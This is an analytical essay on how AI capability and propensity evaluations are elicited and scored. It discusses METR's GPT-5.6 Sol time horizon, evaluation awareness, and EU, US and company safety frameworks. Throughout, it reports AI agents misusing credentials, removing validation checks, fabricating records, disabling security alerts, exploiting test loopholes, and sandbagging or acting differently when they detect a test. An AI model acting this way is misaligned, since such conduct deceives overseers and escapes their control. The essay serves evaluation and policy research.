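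The case against measuring capability apart from motivation is strongest when the danger comes from the system's own conduct. OpenAI audits its agents by giving other agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these audits found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed validation checks blocking their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. In an earlier internal case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

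Switching off an alert is easy, so testing whether an agent can do it would reveal almost nothing. The important measure is how often the agent does it without being asked. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks and misuse a credential in one out of every 10,000, they cause 100 incidents, while more skilful agents with a rate of one in a million would cause one.

Those who favour separation can answer that such rates are too unstable to base decisions on. The startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) found a rate of about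 30% for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark with different loopholes. The two tests may measure somewhat different things, but neither result can serve as the model's general rate of cheating.

Capability scores also vary with the set-up, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. But an evaluator of capability is looking for the best result, so a second test with a higher score improves on the first. For tendencies, a higher rate is not necessarily more accurate, because the evaluator is trying to estimate the rate in actual use, and a test result can be too high or too low.

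Finally, a refusal may reduce risk even if it doesn't limit capability. As long as a company keeps the weights on its own servers, attackers can't fine-tune the refusals away, so a score from the helpful-only version overstates what they would get. How much the refusals help depends on whether repeating a request gets past them. If a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time, independently on each attempt, someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting an answer. If it instead always complies with 2% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, repeating a refused request doesn't help.

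Hubinger would test how easily a model's refusals can be bypassed as part of alignment testing. Reporting this separately from capability seems the better way to credit a company for its safeguards, because a capability score lowered to account for refusals would become wrong if someone stole the weights.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon measured

How evaluators treat a single disposition, such as a tendency to cheat, can greatly change a capability measurement. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the cheating runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

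Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to an entire day. METR runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve of the kind used in educational testing:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log h − log t)))

The logarithm of t, the time a task takes a person, represents difficulty, and the logarithm of h, the model's time horizon, represents ability. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) cautions against reading the horizon as the time a model can keep running. A model might take 20 minutes to complete a task that takes a person 11 hours.

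An invented model, with ten runs at each task length, shows what the scoring rules do to the curve:

| Human time | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

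The success curve crosses 50% at 2 hours if cheating counts as failure, and at about 6.5 hours if the cheating runs are discarded. If cheating counts as success, the model still succeeds 80% of the time on the longest tasks, so the crossing point lies beyond them and the data provide little basis for estimating it.

Counting cheating as failure measures how much work a model completes within the rules when it behaves as it normally does. This is useful to a customer who needs working code. But the score depends on more than skill. If two models are equally skilled, the one that cheats less will tend to score higher. Transformer describes a score of 11.3 hours as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both Anthropic models. That ranking partly reflects how often each model cheated.

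Discarding the cheating runs comes close to Harding and Sharadin's approach, which counts only attempts at the task itself. But it assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded as often in those runs as it did in its honest ones. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its capability. In the invented example, only three runs on the 16-hour tasks remain, and one of them succeeded, which gives a rate of 33%. If the seven discarded runs would all have failed without the cheating, the model's true success rate on those tasks is 10%.

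Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a passing result by any means. In some runs, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Someone worried about computer security might consider this a dangerous skill, and METR's standard rule gives no credit for it. But the skill is little evidence that Sol could have done the long programming tasks, and most people would take a horizon of 270 hours to mean that it could.

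This problem had already come up in a discussion below Hubinger's post, with the video game Qbert as the example. A program trained by reward might score millions of points by finding a bug, without learning to play as an expert does. The discussion treats "can find a way to do this" and "can do what people do" as separate capabilities, and suggests that the second is often more useful to know, because an evaluator may care a great deal about whether a system can replace complex human labour but very little about whether it can find an odd trick.

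If METR detected every case of cheating, the estimate would fall between 11.3 and more than 270 hours, apart from sampling error, no matter how Sol would have done in those runs without cheating. Even the 11.3-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR missed some cheating, that figure could be too high, because some of the apparent successes weren't honest.

METR called none of the figures robust, partly because of the spread between them and the missing data on long tasks. The 270-hour figure was also far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR suspected that its own prompts and the wording of the tasks affected the cheating rate, so even the standard figure might change with different instructions.

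METR still drew a conclusion about risk from other benchmark results and the long-term trend. It believed that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. This seems reasonable, but OpenAI supplied those benchmark results, so the conclusion was less independent than one based on METR's own measurement would have been.

Evaluators usually treat refusals and cheating inconsistently. They correct for refusals, because a refusal hides a skill that someone else could use. But they count cheating as failure, even though a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task. This guards against overstating what the model can do, but understating it is the more serious error when the skill is dangerous.

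### What evaluation awareness does to a score

All four kinds of motivation are harder to deal with if they depend on whether a model recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes measuring alignment with fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that each generation of models is better at detecting tests, so a test environment that one generation treats as real may look artificial to the next. Researchers could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in actual use.

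OpenAI draws on *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real situations. The test checked whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a long task. The real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave well only while being tested. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

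How a model interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised a test. When models correctly inferred that the test concerned respect for warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they inferred instead that it concerned resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. This is presumably because they mistook the genuine warning for an injection and ignored it.

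Some other difference between the cases could explain those two percentages, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered it. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

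Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they strengthened it. There is therefore no reason to expect one correction to work for every test. For example, adding 20 points to a safety score to correct for evaluation awareness might be right for Hsu and Arnesen's test but badly wrong for Hobbhahn's.

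These studies concern how models behave, and their results don't carry over directly to capability scores. A capability test normally states the goal, so the model has less to guess. But Hobbhahn thinks traditional evaluations now provide much weaker evidence about both capability and alignment. According to Business Standard, Anthropic is particularly concerned about models that can both recognize evaluations and deceive, because they could sandbag tests of dangerous capabilities.

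The effect is greatest on low scores. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a test misses the ability 10% of the time when the model has it. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 9%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that a model with the ability would recognise the test and sandbag. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is then about 22%. The effect on high scores is much smaller, because recognising a test doesn't give a model a skill it lacks, although it may encourage the model to look for a way to cheat.

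More realistic tests can help. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models took simulated deployments for evaluations about as often as they did real ones, unlike traditional tests. OpenAI cautions, according to Infobae, that a model may still notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses. Anthropic has built test scenarios from real internal transcripts, Business Standard reports, but acknowledges that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect. It thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

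This uncertainty affects arguments that depend on both capability and alignment. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model is unable to undermine Anthropic's assessment of its alignment, partly because it is not reliable enough at complex tasks. Low scores support this claim about capability only if the model wasn't sandbagging, which is a claim about motivation. Training the model on such tasks, as Hubinger recommends, is one way to avoid this circular reasoning.

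In its review of the report, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It saw a risk that evaluation awareness had weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It recommended investigating both evaluation awareness and unstated misaligned reasoning more deeply.

Evaluation awareness also makes a fall in cheating harder to interpret. peralice tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable in an environment that had an obvious loophole, both with and without an opening line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the rate at which Fable 5.2 used the loophole from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and the comparison covers a single environment.

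If the result holds up more widely, a low cheating rate in a test could mean that a model is honest or that it has recognised the test. METR had anticipated this problem when it evaluated Sol. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because such visible misbehaviour suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think a traditional test before release can rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

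## What public standards and EU rules ask for

METR can ask a developer for deeper access to its systems but can't require it. Governments can write such demands into rules, as the European Union has done in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Appendix 3.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter briefly describes how companies should elicit their models' capabilities. Guidance in the United States addresses some of the same topics but is purely voluntary.

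### The legal standing of the Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act requires these companies to assess and reduce the risks but is relatively vague about how. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to supply the detail, and it came out on July 10, 2025.

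Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, though this is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Other companies have to show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

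The Commission therefore enforces the Act, not Appendix 3.2. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. These powers let it request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

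If the Commission doubts a low score, it can now ask the company how it elicited the model's capabilities, or get access to the model and have someone test it again. A signatory that had ignored Appendix 3.2 would find it harder to show that it had complied, but the Commission would still have to establish a breach of the Act.

### What Appendix 3.2 requires

The Code defines elicitation as technical work that enhances a model so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". This is close to Google DeepMind's definition, but the Code specifies whose effort to assume separately, in Appendix 3.2.

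Signatories to the Code must use elicitation techniques that are "at least state-of-the-art" and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving evaluators (the Code's example is sandbagging). At a minimum, their elicitation must also match what relevant misuse actors could do and the context in which the company expects people to use the model.

The appendix lists adapting the inference budget, rate limits, scaffold and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering, but only as examples ("such as"), so no single one is compulsory. A company that leaves out fine-tuning can still argue that it met the standard, though the argument is weak if a relevant attacker could fine-tune the model.

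Other parts of the Code support the duty to limit under-elicitation. Evaluation teams must have enough compute for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs or refusals that might artificially lower a capability estimate. METR's guidelines class such bugs and refusals as spurious failures. Teams must also have enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods.

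Companies also have to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of possible under-elicitation, improvements in capability after the test, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. If users got 6, 10 and 14 points more out of a company's last three models than its own tests had, the company would find it hard to defend a margin of 3 points for the next one. The Code gives no formula for the size of the margin.

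The duty to limit deception is harder to check. The Code counts it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms, but Appendix 3.2 doesn't say what evidence would show that a company had minimised this risk. Taylor and colleagues' auditing games suggested that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. A company would therefore make a better case by training the model on the kind of task being tested than by only declaring that it had found no sandbagging.

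The Code's definition of elicitation also covers propensities. But evaluators who trained a model until it cheated, for example, would learn little about how often it cheats in actual use. For measuring propensities, the duty to match the expected context of use is more helpful than the duty to minimise under-elicitation.

### One model, two tests

Matching misuse actors and matching expected use can require quite different tests. Suppose the company that built Model M sells it as a programming assistant that works inside customers' code, but also worries that a criminal group might use it to break into other people's software.

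| | Test to match the criminal group | Test to match expected use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Helpful-only version, fine-tuned if the group could do the same | Release version, with its refusals and filters |
| Software | Tools for attacking programs | The company's own product, with access to a customer's files and passwords |
| Inference budget | Thousands of attempts at one target | The product's usual limits |
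| Task | Find a flaw and exploit it | Repair a fault without touching anything else |
| Main question | How much could the group achieve? | What would the assistant do in ordinary work? |

The company can't replace either test with the other. If Model M crashed 72 programs in the attack test, the company still wouldn't know how often the model would misuse a customer's password while repairing a fault. A thousand ordinary repairs might show that it rarely does so, but they wouldn't show what a criminal could achieve by fine-tuning it.

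Matching expected use can also require more elicitation than matching misuse. A lone attacker may have only a chat window, while the company's own staff may run the same model for days with private tools and far more computing power. If the danger is that a model escapes human control, there may be no misuse actor to match, so the company has to rely on the duty to match expected use and the general duty to minimise under-elicitation.

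Signatories also have to consider uses they don't plan. If a signatory knows that customers already run similar models in another company's scaffold, and can't rule out the same use of its own model, the test should cover that scaffold too.

The company largely decides which misuse actors are relevant, because it writes the risk scenarios that define them. The Code requires these scenarios to be "appropriate" in number and detail. If the scenarios involve a lone amateur rather than a team of machine-learning engineers, the company has less elicitation to do.

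The Code is more specific about people who might steal a model. For information security, it describes outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Appendix 3.2 could have described misuse actors in the same way, but it gives no such figures.

During development, companies can run "lighter-touch" evaluations that don't have to meet Appendix 3, including its elicitation requirements. They must complete the full process before release, and again after certain changes in the model's use or risks.

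A company can also skip outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. If the company elicited the old model well and the new one badly, the new model could meet this condition when it shouldn't. The Code reduces this risk by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin for measurement error, but the comparison still depends on eliciting both models with similar effort.

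### Reporting results and registering plans

Before release, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must describe how it elicited the model, how it scored the answers, and how the scores differ between versions and test settings. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model "fully elicited". This prevents a signatory from reporting only the score of a release version that refuses most of the questions.

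The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the invented example with 100 runs, 28 contained spurious failures. Five random samples would include at least one of these about 81% of the time. If only three of the 100 runs involved cheating, five samples would include at least one of them only about 14% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need to do so to detect rare problems.

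The public learns much less than the AI Office. Companies have to publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and the summary can describe results in general terms and leave out commercially sensitive information. An outside researcher may therefore never find out what inference budget or scaffold produced a score, even if the company told the AI Office.

STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, addresses this gap. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that its template lets developers describe their methods and results more thoroughly without publishing dangerous information. They note that full transcripts could reveal details about specific pathogens, scaffolds or weaknesses in safeguards. For example, a company might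 safely publish the number of attempts per question and the inference budget but keep the questions private. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has separate guidance on assessing capabilities.

A good description of methods doesn't show whether a company chose its scoring rule after seeing the results. Under a proposal called PREP-Eval, evaluators would register their plans in advance. A plan could specify the test tasks, the inference budget, which failures to excuse and how to count cheating. METR already had a standard rule for cheating when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but a company without one could pick whichever of several very different figures suited it.

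Elicitation is hard to plan completely, because evaluators learn what is going wrong by watching the model fail. They could register a plan only for the final run on the test set and leave their work on the development set unregistered. They would also need to be free to report extra runs separately. Otherwise, an evaluator who found the registered budget too small would have to either break the plan or publish a score she knew was too low.

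### The American drafts

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has two relevant drafts. One is AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published its second public draft in January 2025. It covers only deliberate misuse, so it has no equivalent of the EU's duty to match expected use.

AI 800-1 recommends that developers maximise a model's performance on evaluation tasks by adjusting prompts and scaffolding, fine-tuning the model, or "other means". It also recommends that, if attackers could apply more effort or resources than the evaluators did, developers account for the difference when they interpret the results. This approach may be more realistic than the EU's demand to match misuse actors, because, as AI 800-1 acknowledges, a developer may be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, resources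 or specialist knowledge.

AI 800-1 also suggests ways to compensate when a red team, which tests a model's safeguards by trying to get past them, has fewer resources than real attackers would. The developer can give the team more access to the model than an attacker would have, or divide a hard task into parts. Suppose attackers could spend a year on a task and the red team has a month. The developer might let the team start from a point that an attacker would need several months to reach. If the team still fails, this is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than if it had failed from the beginning. But someone has to judge whether the head start makes up for the missing eleven months, and AI 800-1 doesn't provide a way to calculate this.

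A company may also start with cheap automated tests to indicate that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and run more expensive tests only if the results are inconclusive or suggest a risk. This saves money, but it means the test with the least elicitation can end the investigation. A low score on a cheap test is reassuring only if the test is easier than the real task and the evaluators made a serious attempt to get a good result. AI 800-1 says that the red team's stand-in tasks should be at least as easy as causing the harm they represent, but it doesn't repeat this for the cheap tests.

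AI 800-1 suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a larger product. Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code mentions sandbagging, but AI 800-1's recommendations on capability tests and red-teaming don't. A developer could follow those recommendations without checking whether the model was holding back, although fine-tuning to maximise performance might happen to stop it from doing so.

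AI 800-1 recommends that developers describe each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the prompts and inference settings. They should also record the red team's expertise, resources, access and time. A reader could use these to estimate how far the team's capabilities fell short of an attacker's. The draft also recommends regular public reports, with as much detail as developers can share without creating new dangers.

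AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation took comments on an initial public draft until March 31, 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's practices are also voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), the international network whose guide recommends splitting test tasks three ways, referred readers to AI 800-2 for more on agent reliability and scaffold design. The network's guide does not cover safeguard testing, so it is of little help to a company that wants to know whether its model's refusals would withstand an attack.

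### When evaluators don't have the access they need

A rule can require a method that an outside evaluator cannot use. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to help companies and evaluators specify which level they mean. They think these levels correspond to three terms in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Term in the Code |
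|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query it before release, use a helpful-only version, read its reasoning, switch off filters | Best practice |
| 2 | Also fine-tune it on their own data, change how the software picks tokens, and see the probability of each token | State of the art |
| 3 | Also view and change its internal values, and choose what fine-tuning optimises | More innovative |

With level 1 access, outside evaluators could run Model M in the set-ups that scored 18, 31 and 57, but couldn't produce the fine-tuned version that scored 72. If Model M's weights were public or customers could fine-tune it, the evaluators couldn't match what an attacker could do.

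Charnock and colleagues regard level 1 as the minimum access that companies must give outside evaluators under the Code. But those evaluations must also meet Appendix 3 of the Code, which requires state-of-the-art elicitation. A company could therefore provide this minimum access and still make the required elicitation impossible. Charnock and colleagues warn that neither best practice nor the state of the art is necessarily enough to comply.

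An evaluator who has only the release version of Model M, and no helpful-only version, can try to prompt it into complying, but this takes time and may not work on every program. The resulting score would depend partly on how good she was at getting around refusals.

More access can also make a short test more precise. If evaluators can see that a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%, they don't have to estimate that figure by sampling hundreds of answers. This works best for short answers, because many different long answers may be correct.

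Companies have reasons to limit access. An evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, or leak training examples that make a model more dangerous. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design that competitors would like to know. Charnock and colleagues think companies can largely manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, using confidentiality agreements and recording what evaluators do. They think companies could provide level 2 access today because it is unlikely to create significant security risks. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried level 3 on a model with private weights.

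Evaluators also need enough time to make use of their access. The Code gives a figure of 20 business days, but Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators may be able to run existing tests, but they probably can't build a new scaffold, fine-tune the model and rerun whatever went wrong. During a longer test, however, the company may change the model and release a version that the evaluators never saw.

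Another standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires technical access that is "sufficient" to assess the characteristics in question. The Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when users will have it. This is a clear rule for misuse by customers, but it does not cover a thief who copies the weights or a model whose sandbagging only training would remove.

### Whether "state of the art" should come with a number

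Charnock and colleagues criticise the Code and AEF-1 for not specifying when each kind of access is necessary. The same criticism applies to elicitation. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. It defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as best at the time. Neither definition gives a number of tokens, attempts or working hours.

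Suppose two companies use the same recent scaffold, one with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and the other with a limit of 50 million. Both could claim to use a state-of-the-art technique, but judging by the AI Security Institute's results for security tasks, they could report very different time horizons for the same model.

Checking whether a company used each method doesn't show whether more effort would have raised its models' scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the methods in Appendix 3.2 with what eight companies reported. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records that Anthropic used flexible token limits in security tests and reported results for five attempts in some chemical, biological and nuclear risk tests. This shows that Anthropic adapted the inference budget, but not whether a larger budget would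 have raised the scores.

The usual argument against a fixed amount is that it would soon be out of date. The Code says that, because AI is developing so fast, it should be interpreted in light of its purpose so that it stays "future-proof". Four months after the Code was published, companies were releasing models that, the AI Security Institute found, could make good use of far larger budgets than evaluators typically allowed. A token limit based on normal practice in July 2025 would have understated what those models could do, and companies could have cited it as a reason not to use more.

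This is a good argument against a fixed maximum, but a weaker one against a minimum. An outdated minimum would be too low, but it would still stop companies from doing even less, and they would still have to go beyond it where state-of-the-art methods required more. The Code already uses minimum figures, requiring at least five samples and suggesting at least 20 business days. The AI Office could publish a minimum inference budget in its guidance and revise it every year without changing the Code.

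A rule could also specify when to stop instead of setting a fixed budget. For example, evaluators could keep raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks, as the AI Security Institute has suggested. The budget would then adjust to each new model, though it could become very large for models that keep improving. Such a rule also wouldn't specify how long to look for a better scaffold.

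Until there is a required amount of elicitation or a rule for when to stop, the AI Office can judge individual cases. Signatories must record why they chose a method as best practice or state of the art, and show that record to the AI Office on request. If the AI Office published some of its judgements, other companies would have a better idea of how much elicitation is enough.

### The documents compared

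METR's guidelines and the AI Security Institute's protocol are voluntary too, but they give evaluators more practical instructions than the EU and US documents do.

| Document | What to measure | Whose effort to assume | Methods named | Refusals and sandbagging | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's Code | The full range of capabilities and propensities likely to be attainable | Relevant misuse actors, and the expected context of use | Inference budget, rate limits, scaffold, tools, fine-tuning, prompts | Fix refusals that lower the estimate; minimise the risk of sandbagging | Elicitation, scoring and at least five random samples per evaluation, to the AI Office |
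| U.S. AI Safety Institute's AI 800-1 | Performance on tasks related to misuse | Attackers, with an allowance for effort the evaluators couldn't match | Prompts, scaffold, fine-tuning, other means | Consider testing without safeguards; no recommendation on sandbagging in capability tests | Enough detail to reproduce each evaluation, and the red team's resources, access and time |
| METR's guidelines | The score after correcting easily fixed failures | A small, experienced team working for up to a month | Basic fine-tuning, tools, scaffold, repeated repairs on a development set | Correct refusals as spurious failures; optional check with a password-locked model | The reason for each failed test run, and a declaration that no easy improvement is known |
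| AI Security Institute's protocol | Improvement over a baseline | The institute's own researchers | Prompts, tools, several copies of a model criticising each other's work | Find and fix "egregious failures" | Negative results as well as positive ones |

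## What AI companies promise and report

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve AI developers that published safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. A safety framework is a company's own policy on how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The company's system cards and risk reports describe the tests it ran on particular models.

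The frameworks contain few specific promises about elicitation, and Anthropic's has become less specific over time. Some companies disclose more in their reports, but rarely enough for a reader to work out how much effort went into a given score.

### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set numbers for elicitation. The company replaced them a year later and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes it possible to compare the versions:

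| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | 1% of compute | Match the expected efforts of potential adversaries | None specified |
| Safety margin | A sixfold buffer | Informal estimates of how scaling and new research would raise scores | None specified |
| Reassessment | After three months | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements made after training | A Risk Report every three to six months, and extra analyses for some new models |

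Effective compute includes gains from better training methods as well as from extra computing. If a company uses three times as much computing and its training methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

For Model N, the invented model that crashed 38 programs, a sixfold buffer might be worth about 9 points. Its developer's models gained 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and 12 × log₁₀ 6 is about 9. The adjusted score would be 47, still below the 50 at which the developer had to add safeguards. But the buffer also has to cover growth in the model itself. If the company retests only after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 is left for better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a factor of 5, so a single technique that the evaluators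 hadn't tried could exceed the remaining buffer.

Anthropic said it dropped the numbers because specific methods may become outdated and because the science of evaluations was too immature to predict the right buffer with confidence. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy required. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low and said it had begun to track such gaps.

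According to the same review, Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Under the three-month rule, teams had put frequent testing ahead of better methods, and Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation. The longer interval allows better elicitation, but it also gives users more time to find something the evaluators missed.

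The six-month rule, which made progress in elicitation a reason to retest a model even if its weights hadn't changed, no longer applies in its original form. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, and each one must include capability evaluations of every model the company has released to the public. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to rerun those evaluations with newer methods. If a model scored 40 in January and a scaffold invented in May would raise its score to 55, a July report could apparently still give the score as 40. That would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but an outsider would struggle to show that the company had broken a rule.

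A better elicitation technique for an old public model also doesn't trigger one of the extra analyses between reports. Anthropic promises these when it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The company has also dropped a follow-up capability assessment. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required one when Anthropic upgraded a model's safeguards, to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

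### The attackers in Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's policy now mentions "elicitation" only in its changelog, and it has no rule about helpful-only versions or the number of attempts. It describes the people a model might help in more detail than the EU Code describes misuse actors. For known chemical and biological weapons, they are individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if it can replace a scientist such a team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

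Anthropic suggests comparing this with a world where the team has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed comparison avoids a problem seen with gpt-oss, that each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last.

Evaluators could infer much of the necessary elicitation from these descriptions. For example, a team with millions of dollars could afford to fine-tune a stolen model, and Anthropic's recommendations for the industry mention stolen or modified weights. A test of what such a team could do should therefore include fine-tuning. But the policy doesn't state this requirement, so evaluators have to infer it, and a company that wanted a low score could avoid doing so.

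Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It had already run into this difficulty in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research. It wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A rule about the number of tokens or attempts wouldn't have removed that problem, but it would have shown readers what the judgement was based on.

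Anthropic sometimes recommends more in its research than its policy requires. In a November 2026 paper, according to Business Standard, it recommended testing safeguards with whole conversations, because a model may refuse a request but comply after several follow-up questions. Anthropic fails a model that gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. A single-prompt test would miss what a user could get by persisting, but the company's scaling policy does not rule out relying on one.

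A company whose policy doesn't mention elicitation still has to meet its other duties. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in separate documents, and as a signatory to the EU Code it must still use state-of-the-art elicitation.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). When OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document on Californian and EU rules in May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

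In its Preparedness Framework, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability. It plans to use cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and, less often, more rigorous "Deep Dives". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations.

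OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, computer security, and AI self-improvement. It puts sandbagging in a separate group of research categories, which it describes as areas where OpenAI is still developing its threat models and elicitation techniques. A finding that a model sandbags would therefore not in itself cross a threshold, even though it would cast doubt on every low score in the other categories.

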